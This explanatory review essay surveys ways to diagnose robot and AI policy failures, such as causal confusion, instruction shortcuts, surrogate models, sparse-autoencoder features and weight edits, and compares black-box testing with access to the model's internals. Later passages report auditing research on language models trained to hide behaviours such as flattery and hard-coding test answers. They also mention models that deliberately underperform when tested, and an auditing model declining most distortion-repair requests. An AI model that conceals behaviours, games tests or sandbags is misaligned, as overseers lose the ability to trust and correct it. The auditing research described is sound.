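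Expert actions were ineffective on Atari. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with an expert is an imperfect substitute for the reward. In Pong, for example, the paddle's direction rarely matters while the ball is far away, but one wrong move as the ball arrives loses the point. Counting agreements, as DFA's action matching does, gives both kinds of disagreement the same weight.

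Both kinds of evidence work less well when each input mixes several properties. The researchers rotated MountainCar's three inputs so that each combined the car's state with its previous action, which meant that no mask could remove the previous action alone. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Evidence | Separate inputs | Mixed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Returns from 30 episodes | −137 | −145 |
| Expert actions from 20 queries | −140 | −165 |

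### From returns to a user's yes or no

Success labels could probably replace returns, since the method needs only one number per run, though de Haan and colleagues didn't test this substitution. Labels would reflect the true reward rather than a programmed one, but each would carry less information than a graded return.

The method needs more labels when the misleading input has a smaller effect on success. Suppose hiding the brake light raises success from 20% to 60%. With ten labelled runs for each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 20 percentage points, so the expected gap of 40 would usually be noticeable. If hiding the light raises success only from 45% to 55%, the method needs about 400 labels in total for the same confidence. At two seconds per label, answering takes about 13 minutes, plus the time to watch 400 runs. If the policy fails under every mask, the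 labels are all "no" and can't be used to tell which inputs misled it.

The closest test to this used a coarse score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, adapted the masks to a simulated robot that passes a cube from one arm to the other. Each run earned up to 4 points, for touching the cube, lifting it, attempting the transfer and completing it. Six irrelevant cubes lay on the table during training. Removing them cut an ordinary policy's success rate from 89% to 23%. Their version, Causal-ACT, used 50 scored runs to select a mask and succeeded 82% of the time without the extra cubes.

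Chen and colleagues argue that the inputs don't need to represent separate properties. They prove that the rule from the right inputs to the action is well defined even if the inputs influence one another, but not that a search will find those inputs. Causal-ACT masks 153,600 image features, and 50 scores can't determine the separate effect of each. The search was still useful, since a random mask gave only 48% success, but a user couldn't learn from a list of unnamed features that the extra cubes misled the policy.

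A more basic obstacle is that the policy must learn to handle masks during training. Someone who receives a finished policy can't add this ability without retraining it, so the method doesn't work on a strict black box. The user can still hide inputs from outside, by taping over the brake light or giving a blank instruction, but the policy may then fail only because it has never encountered a blank. Even Causal-ACT succeeded in only 2% of runs when it received every feature at once, a case its random training masks had almost never produced. With an ordinary policy, success after hiding an input is therefore easier to interpret than failure, because it shows that the policy could do without that input, at least in that scene.

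### Choosing the starting state instead

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) find misleading inputs without returns or expert queries. They rely on the fact that whoever records demonstrations can usually choose how each one starts.

In the driving example, someone would start each demonstration with a pedestrian at a random distance and the car at a random speed. The driver hasn't acted yet, so the brake light has no connection to either. The method keeps an input $O^j$ only if some property $S^i$ of the starting state is related both to that input and to one of the expert's actions soon afterwards:

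$$S_1^i \not\perp O_1^j \quad\text{and}\quad S_1^i \not\perp A_t^k \quad\text{for some early step } t.$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means that two quantities are statistically dependent. The pedestrian's distance is related to the pedestrian's size in the image and to the driver's braking, so the method keeps the image of the pedestrian. Nothing in the starting state is related to the light, so the method hides the light.

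With enough demonstrations, the method provably never hides an input the expert uses. The proof assumes, among other things, that the expert follows the same rule throughout and reacts within a limited time. The method may still keep inputs the expert ignores. For example, it would keep a pedestrian's shadow because the shadow depends on where the pedestrian is, even if the driver never looks at it.

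Pfrommer and colleagues tried this on two simulated tasks with the previous action displayed in a corner of the image. It worked almost as well as covering the corner by hand when the task was to balance a pole on a cart. It fell short of that when a two-jointed arm had to reach a target, probably because the image encoder hadn't fully separated the relevant properties from the misleading one.

This approach identifies what the demonstrator responds to, which is evidence about the user's wishes, but unlike masks scored by returns, it doesn't test a finished policy. It also requires measuring the starting state and collecting many demonstrations, which is a lot to ask of someone at home.

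### Learned rewards can make the same mistake

Training the policy on a reward learned from the user's judgements might avoid some of these problems, but the learned reward can also depend on the wrong property. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used a program instead of a person to compare simulated runs. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons, then trained policies on the learned rewards.

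| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most of the recorded runs. Moving the spoon in one direction therefore nearly always brought it closer to the mouth, and the reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The policy then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. As with the brake light, the held-out comparisons didn't reveal the error because they came from the same kinds of run.

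Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance on the reaching task but couldn't fix feeding, because the reward model needed the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Mistakes in the comparisons made the policies worse even when test accuracy stayed high, and so did missing information. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing information had harmed the reward model rather than the robot's ability to feed someone.

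*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion and relates it to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right during training, so an agent can learn to run right rather than to get the coin. Success labels from those levels fit both goals, however many there are, but labels from levels where the coin has been moved can tell the goals apart.

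### Do robot policies use the instruction?

Many recent tests check for the same kind of confusion in policies that take camera images and an instruction. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0, a general-purpose robot policy, on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own instruction and camera position. When they gave the second instruction with the first camera position, the robot carried out the first instruction. It succeeded in 20% of runs with such swapped pairings. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, success rose to 75%.

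Success exposed the shortcut because the researchers knew which pairing to break. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify the specific shortcuts policies learn from very large, mixed datasets.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) show that a test can easily miss a shortcut. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks, they compared a normal policy with one trained with the instruction hidden.

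| LIBERO test set | Instruction hidden | Instruction given |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three sets, each scene goes with a single task, so a policy can infer the task from the picture, and its scores can't show whether it uses the instructions. In Goal, the same bowl might belong in the drawer or on the stove, so the normal policy's 97.4% means it uses instructions when it needs them.

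Tests on finished policies use the same logic and require only black-box access. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenVLA-OFT, a policy of this type, a blank instruction, and its success on the Object set hardly changed. When policies were asked for a different object in the scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the robots still tended to go for the original object. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that the robot moved in nearly the same way after a string of random letters as after the real instruction. It also reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there. *LangGap* (2026) found that π0.5, a successor to π0 that scores over 95% on LIBERO, never succeeded when the instruction named a new target location and succeeded in 29.3% of cases when it named a different object.

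These policies do respond to wording. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". A policy that ignored the words would have done equally well with both. The results are compatible if the policy responds to familiar phrases without reliably connecting them to objects. In Fei and colleagues' own tests, rewording the instructions lowered success by an average of 25 percentage points across ten policies.

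The wording of an instruction is a convenient input for a user to test, since changing a sentence takes less effort than rearranging a room. Testing it can also lead to a fix that doesn't change the policy. Watts and Cui had a language model turn the results of many phrasings into ten to twenty rules for rewording instructions, which raised π0.5's success on LIBERO tasks from 93.6% to 97.8%.

### What to vary, and when to ask

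Without such deliberate changes, comparing failures with successes can identify the wrong cause. Agia describes a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top of it and horizontally if not. In the demonstrations, the horizontal pull went with a white background, and the policy learned that connection. It therefore pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, which made that book fall, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. A method that trained classifiers to distinguish failed from successful states identified the stacked book as the cause instead of the background. Another method traced the failures to particular demonstrations and rebalanced the training data, which raised success to 84%, but a black-box user doesn't have those demonstrations.

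Recording only success or failure for each run can also group together failures with different causes. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) added look-alike objects to a simulated task in which a robot arm puts an object in a container, and measured success at each stage. Without the look-alikes, the policy succeeded 99.7% of the time. With three extra objects of the target's colour, it picked up the right object in only 39% of runs, but when it did, it nearly always lifted and placed it correctly. With two extra containers of the right shape, it picked up the right object in 97.5% of runs, but placed it correctly after only 34% of successful lifts.

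Overall success would be about 35% in the first case and no more than 33% in the second, so it would be hard to tell them apart from labels on whole runs. Asking "Did it pick up the right thing?" and then "Did it put it in the right place?" would separate the two problems and take the user only a few seconds more. Chavan and colleagues caution that the roles of colour and shape may be specific to the objects they used, so a user's robot would need its own look-alikes.

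## How much is lost by not seeing inside the policy?

Finding a misleading input without seeing inside the policy can take many runs, because someone has to change the input and see what happens. A researcher who has the policy's weights can calculate how strongly each input affects an action. Ziegler and colleagues compared the two approaches on their simulated four-legged robot, which couldn't walk when its gyroscope had a constant error.

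### Finding a faulty sensor with a readable model

Their readable model, or surrogate, predicts the policy's command for each of the robot's 12 joints. It splits the command into a regular gait, which repeats with every stride, and a correction that depends on the sensors:

$$u_{t,j} = u^{\text{gait}}_j(\varphi_t, v) + r_{t,j}, \qquad r_{t,j} = b_j(\varphi_t, v) + \sum_i c_{i,t,j}.$$

Here $\varphi_t$ is the point in the stride, $v$ is the commanded speed, $b_j$ is the part of the correction that doesn't depend on the sensors, and $c_{i,t,j}$ is what input $i$ contributes to joint $j$. (The surrogate also caps the correction, which the formula omits.) Because the correction is a sum, it is easy to trace back to individual sensors. The method works as follows:

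1. From fault-free runs, it records the normal size and spread of each joint's correction at 20 points in the stride, and the normal contribution of each input.
2. In a faulty run, it flags every moment when a joint's correction is more than two standard deviations from normal.
3. It scores each sensor by how far its contributions pushed the flagged corrections in the abnormal direction.
4. It selects the sensor with the highest score.

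If $U$ is the set of inputs from one sensor and bars mark normal values for that point in the stride, the score is

$$S_U = \sum_{(t,j)\ \text{flagged}}\ \sum_{i\in U}\left(c_{i,t,j}-\bar c_{i,j}\right)\operatorname{sgn}\left(r_{t,j}-\bar r_j\right).$$

Suppose the correction for one joint is normally 0.02 but is now 0.12. If a leg sensor contributes 0.09 instead of its usual 0.01, its score for that moment is +0.08. If the gyroscope contributes −0.01 instead of its usual 0.01, its score is −0.02, because it pushed the joint back towards normal.

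The researchers compared this with two other methods. One looks for the sensor with the most unusual readings. The other weights each unusual reading by the gradient, which measures how strongly the policy's action responds to that input, so it needs access to the policy's internals. To test the diagnoses, the researchers replaced the suspect sensor's reading with its normal value for that point in the stride. If the reading normally varies little, they instead subtracted an estimated constant error.

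| Method | Needs internals | Right sensor, of 37 faults | Walked after repair, of 640 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | – | 259 |
| Most unusual readings | No | 8 | 248 |
| Surrogate | No | 27 | 429 |
| Gradients | Yes | 33 | 408 |
| Researchers supply the right sensor | – | 37 | 451 |

Looking for unusual readings probably works badly because once a robot staggers, many of its healthy sensors soon give unusual readings too. The difference between 27 and 33 could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The surrogate's small lead in repair is less likely to be due to chance, but the repair runs covered only 20 of the faults. Nine of those came from a group the researchers chose because the surrogate did well on it in early tests. With repair, the robot walked in 76% of runs on those nine faults, up from 32%, and in 60% of runs on the other eleven, up from 47%.

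Gradients did better than the surrogate on two other four-legged robots, Go1 and ANYmal C. Without repair, the robots walked in 359 of 704 runs, compared with 570 with the surrogate and 602 with gradients. So the surrogate provided most of the benefit without access to the policy's internals, at least for sensor faults in simulation.

The method can also work during a run, without anyone reporting a problem. In that mode, the robot walked in 382 of the 640 runs, and the method raised no alarms in 64 fault-free runs. But it couldn't act until about 5.5 seconds into a run.

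Ziegler and colleagues fitted a second surrogate to the same data, using boosted decision trees. The two surrogates predicted the policy's normal actions almost equally well ($R^2$ of 0.976 and 0.977), but the tree surrogate identified only 5 of the 37 faulty sensors. Repair based on its diagnoses was not significantly better than no repair. One likely reason is that many sensors rise and fall together in a normal stride, so models can make the same predictions from different sensors. The prediction score can't show which sensors the policy relies on, just as held-out driving data couldn't reveal that a policy was braking in response to a brake light. A better check is to add a known fault to the inputs and see whether the surrogate identifies it.

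### Access to the weights, or enough calculation?

A black-box user can also estimate gradients by changing each input slightly and calling the policy again. This takes about one extra call per input, so part of the advantage of having the weights is needing less computation.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested this on small networks that predict whether a patient will die after a brain haemorrhage. They trained the networks on simulated patients and planted a relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. GPT-6 Astra then had to describe what each network computed.

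When Astra had the weights but couldn't run code, it became unreliable at 3,457 weights, and in one condition it found the planted interaction in only one of three runs. When it could run code, it found the planted relationship in networks of up to 38,401 weights, both in all 27 runs where the code could use the weights and in all 12 where the code could only request predictions.

The result also held for models trained on real patients' data. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the same researchers planted flaws in 24 models trained on data from a stroke trial, and Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs using predictions alone. For two neural networks without planted flaws, they also gave Astra the weights, which raised the $R^2$ of its description only from 0.947 to 0.951. Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports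 that a program could check failed. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, so a user would have to sort through the reports.

These models take 20 to 25 numbers as input and return an answer almost instantly. A robot policy takes camera images, and answering a question about a whole run requires running the policy from start to finish. The results therefore apply better to single decisions, which a user can replay quickly, than to failures that develop over a minute of movement.

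In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on 56 language models that they had trained to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattery, and not to admit it. An investigating agent that could only chat with the model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most useful addition, a black-box tool that gave the model many varied texts to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined or changed the model's internals raised the success rate for some models (from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for one group) but lowered it for others.

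Some of the internal tools found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. In one case, the hidden behaviour was hard-coding the answers to tests. Internal features pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might make better use of the internal evidence.

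### Reading a robot's internal features

Gradients show which inputs affected an action but not what the policy made of them. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* presents a method called MIND, which looks for human concepts inside the network. At each step, a layer of the network produces activations, which are long lists of numbers. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, because each one mixes parts of many concepts. MIND uses a sparse autoencoder to separate them. It rebuilds each list $x$ as a sum of directions $u_i$ from a large dictionary:

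$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i, \qquad \text{minimising}\quad \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i \alpha_i.$$

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most of the $\alpha_i$ at zero. The dictionary for OpenVLA has 16,384 directions, or features, and only about 50 are active in any one list.

MIND then compares each feature with facts recorded by the simulator, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the gripper closes next". It names a feature after a fact only if the fact is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active and the name also holds on new runs. To test whether a feature affects the robot's actions, the researchers held it at a high value while the robot ran. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement in OpenVLA, the arm then moved in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. In π0.5, raising the feature for moving one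 way sent the arm the other way. So a feature that predicts an action well can still have the wrong effect when someone uses it to change the policy.

MIND's alarm score is a weighted sum of how long each named feature has been active and how often it switches on and off, so users can easily see which features raised it. An observer who sees a gripper close short of a bowl can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. MIND reports early closing if the feature for closing is active and the one for being near the bowl is not.

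On π0.5 in simulation, the alarm caught 99% of failures, with false alarms on 3% of successful runs. It typically came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 158 steps for a black-box rule that raised an alarm when a run lasted unusually long. That rule is a weak baseline, and a monitor that estimates progress from video would have been a fairer comparison. In a real-robot task with a pot and its lid, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm in eight successful runs.

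MIND was much worse at explaining failures than at detecting them. A language model turned MIND's record of active features into a short diagnosis, which gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases and 3 of 8 cases on the real robot. The researchers attribute this low accuracy to task stages missing from the concept list. On the robot, the diagnoses often confused failing to grasp the lid with failing to place it, because features for holding the lid briefly became active even when the hand wasn't holding it. A person watching the arm could often tell these two failures apart. The researchers determined the correct failure types from the simulator, the cameras and the hand's joint sensors, not from the policy's internals.

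Internals can also help explain a pattern found in several outside tests, which suggested that robots repeat familiar movements whatever the instruction. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) copied π0.5's activations from one task into a run of another. In 99.6% of 1,968 runs, the robot reproduced the first task's movement, even though its cameras showed the second task's scene.

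Some failures have a less clear internal signature. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a web agent that chose actions missing from the list it had been given, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist. Changing the activations along one direction corrected 85% of these mistakes but spoiled 7% of valid actions. A small change in the list's format removed much of the effect, and the researchers found no features in ready-made sparse autoencoders that explained the mistakes. Someone who can't see inside the agent can still catch every such action by checking it against the list, but only after the agent has chosen it.

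### Seven AI editors and a dropped cube

Internal access might help repair a failure even when it can't explain it. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) studied a simulated robot running π0.5 that was told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl". It usually picked up the cube and dropped it before reaching the bowl.

They replayed 21 of these moments with the same images, robot position and random noise, changing only the words. Renaming the cube made no difference. When "in the bowl" came right after "the cube", as in "put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl", only one to three of the drops still happened. They concluded that the policy had applied "in the bowl" only to the banana.

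This diagnosis needed control over the policy's inputs and noise, but only the repair needed access to its internals. Abbas and Seraj recorded how the clearer wording changed the activations, then calculated a change to the weights that would have nearly the same effect under the original wording. If the rows of $K$ are a layer's inputs under the original wording and the rows of $V$ are the activation changes to reproduce, the method finds a small weight change $\Delta W$ such that $K\,\Delta W \approx V$.

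The edit raised success from 27 to 106 of 128 new runs. But a black-box user could have used the clearer wording instead. On 64 of the same starts, the original policy succeeded 57 times with the clearer wording, while the edited policy succeeded 50 times with the original wording. The edit's main advantage is that it also helped with two other tasks. In one of them, picking up eyeglasses, success rose from 22 to 44 of 64 runs.

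The researchers then gave seven separate sessions of Claude Opus one failing task each. To diagnose the failure, each session could examine the policy's weights and activations and reword its instructions, but it couldn't train the policy. It could test at most two edits before submitting one or leaving the policy unchanged.

| Task | Submission | Successes in 64 new runs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
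| Put the cube, then the banana, in the bowl | Edit | 11 → 27 |
| Pick up eyeglasses | Edit | 18 → 27 |
| Put the mustard in the left bin | Edit | 8 → 11 |
| Put the cube left of the bowl | No change | – |
| Stack three cubes | No change | – |
| Stack the yellow block on the red one | No change | – |
| Pick up a flat box | No change | – |

Only the first improvement is clearly more than luck, since rerunning the unedited policy from the same starts changed about a third of the outcomes. In one task, the unedited policy's score fell from 14 to 8 out of 16 when rerun. The successful editor had found on its own that "Put the cube in the bowl" prevented the drops.

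Some of the other diagnoses were correct but didn't lead to a repair. In the mustard task, an edit sent the bottle towards the correct bin in 30 of 32 practice runs, but the bottle still slipped out of the gripper. When given more time, the stacking editor nearly eliminated its target problem, which was the gripper closing on empty air. Success rose only from 35 to 39 of 64, because the robot still couldn't place the third cube accurately.

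In the yellow-block task, the arm often reached for a nearby Rubik's cube with a yellow face. Inside the network, the part that processes images and words distinguished the two objects clearly, but the part that produces movements barely used the distinction. Finding this required internal access, because watching the arm couldn't show which part caused the confusion. Even so, three attempts to strengthen the connection between the two parts all did worse than the unedited policy, each succeeding in 21 of 64 runs compared with 28.

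Abbas and Seraj suggest editing a policy when some input makes it do the right thing, and training it when none does. A user can look for such an input without seeing inside the policy.

### Was it the wrong goal or poor execution?

The cube and the mustard illustrate a distinction that Peng, Ho and colleagues drew in *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift* (2022), a workshop study that preceded DFA. In a goal (or "what") failure, the policy doesn't correctly infer what the user wants. In an execution (or "how") failure, it has the right goal but doesn't know which actions will achieve it. The researchers argue that the type of failure should determine how to retrain the policy.

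In one study, researchers trained a policy to produce an attention mask, which shows the parts of the scene it is using for the task. If a robot knocks over a blue mug while reaching for a red one, its movements may not reveal which mug it was after. A mask that shows only the blue mug would point to a goal failure, while one that shows the red mug would point to clumsy execution. People who saw the masks identified the type of failure significantly better than people who saw only the actions, and their answers then helped improve the policy. However, like the input masks of de Haan and colleagues, the attention mask has to be part of the policy's training.

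Rewording the instruction can sometimes show whether a policy failed because it had the wrong goal or because it lacked the skill, even when users can't see inside it. If the policy succeeds under a clearer instruction, it has the skill, so the original failure probably concerned the goal. Failure under every wording tried is weaker evidence that the policy lacks the skill, because the user may not have found the right words.

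The mask diagnoses a failure only when a person compares it with what they wanted. How much the person contributes depends on the failure. A constant gyroscope error is always unwanted, so Ziegler and colleagues' method needs little from the user beyond a command for where to walk and how fast. MIND needs people to decide which runs count as successes and which concepts belong on its list. Abbas and Seraj's editing method needs a wording that works, which is in effect a clearer statement of what the user meant.

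Even complete access to a model can't always show whether its predictions are right. One of Liu and Yang's medical networks predicted unusually low risk for women farmers over 65 because its training data left out many of their deaths, as might happen if families took dying patients home. From the weights, an auditor can see that the prediction is low for this group, but not whether those women really die less often or their deaths went unrecorded. Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to find or repair such distortions when it wasn't explicitly told to choose its own standard of comparison, often because the request gave no such standard. When told to choose one, it always answered, but a model's standard may differ from the user's.

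### When to insist on internal access

Many investigators can't get the policy's weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that even a company that runs someone else's model typically has only its logs, instructions and records of tool use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making companies more secretive, which increases the need for black-box methods. Some robot policies, including OpenVLA and π0.5, do have public weights.

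When a robot drops a cube, asking for the policy's weights is rarely the best first step. Rewording the instruction, replaying decisions and testing a well-validated surrogate can reveal many causes, and the same tests still work after the provider replaces the policy. Internal methods have to be redone for each new network. For example, MIND's autoencoders for OpenVLA needed three to four million activation vectors for each set of tasks, along with concept labels.

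Providers would help such a user more by allowing controlled replay. Abbas and Seraj could isolate the effect of the wording only because they kept the images, the robot's position and the noise the same. Without revealing the weights, a provider could offer this through an ordinary interface, along with the policy's planned actions and a guarantee that the version won't change during an investigation.

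The case for internal access is stronger when a failure is dangerous, when outside tests would take too many runs, or when the policy may behave differently under testing. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. In such cases a user could label every ordinary run "yes", and an investigator would have good reason to insist on access to the weights.
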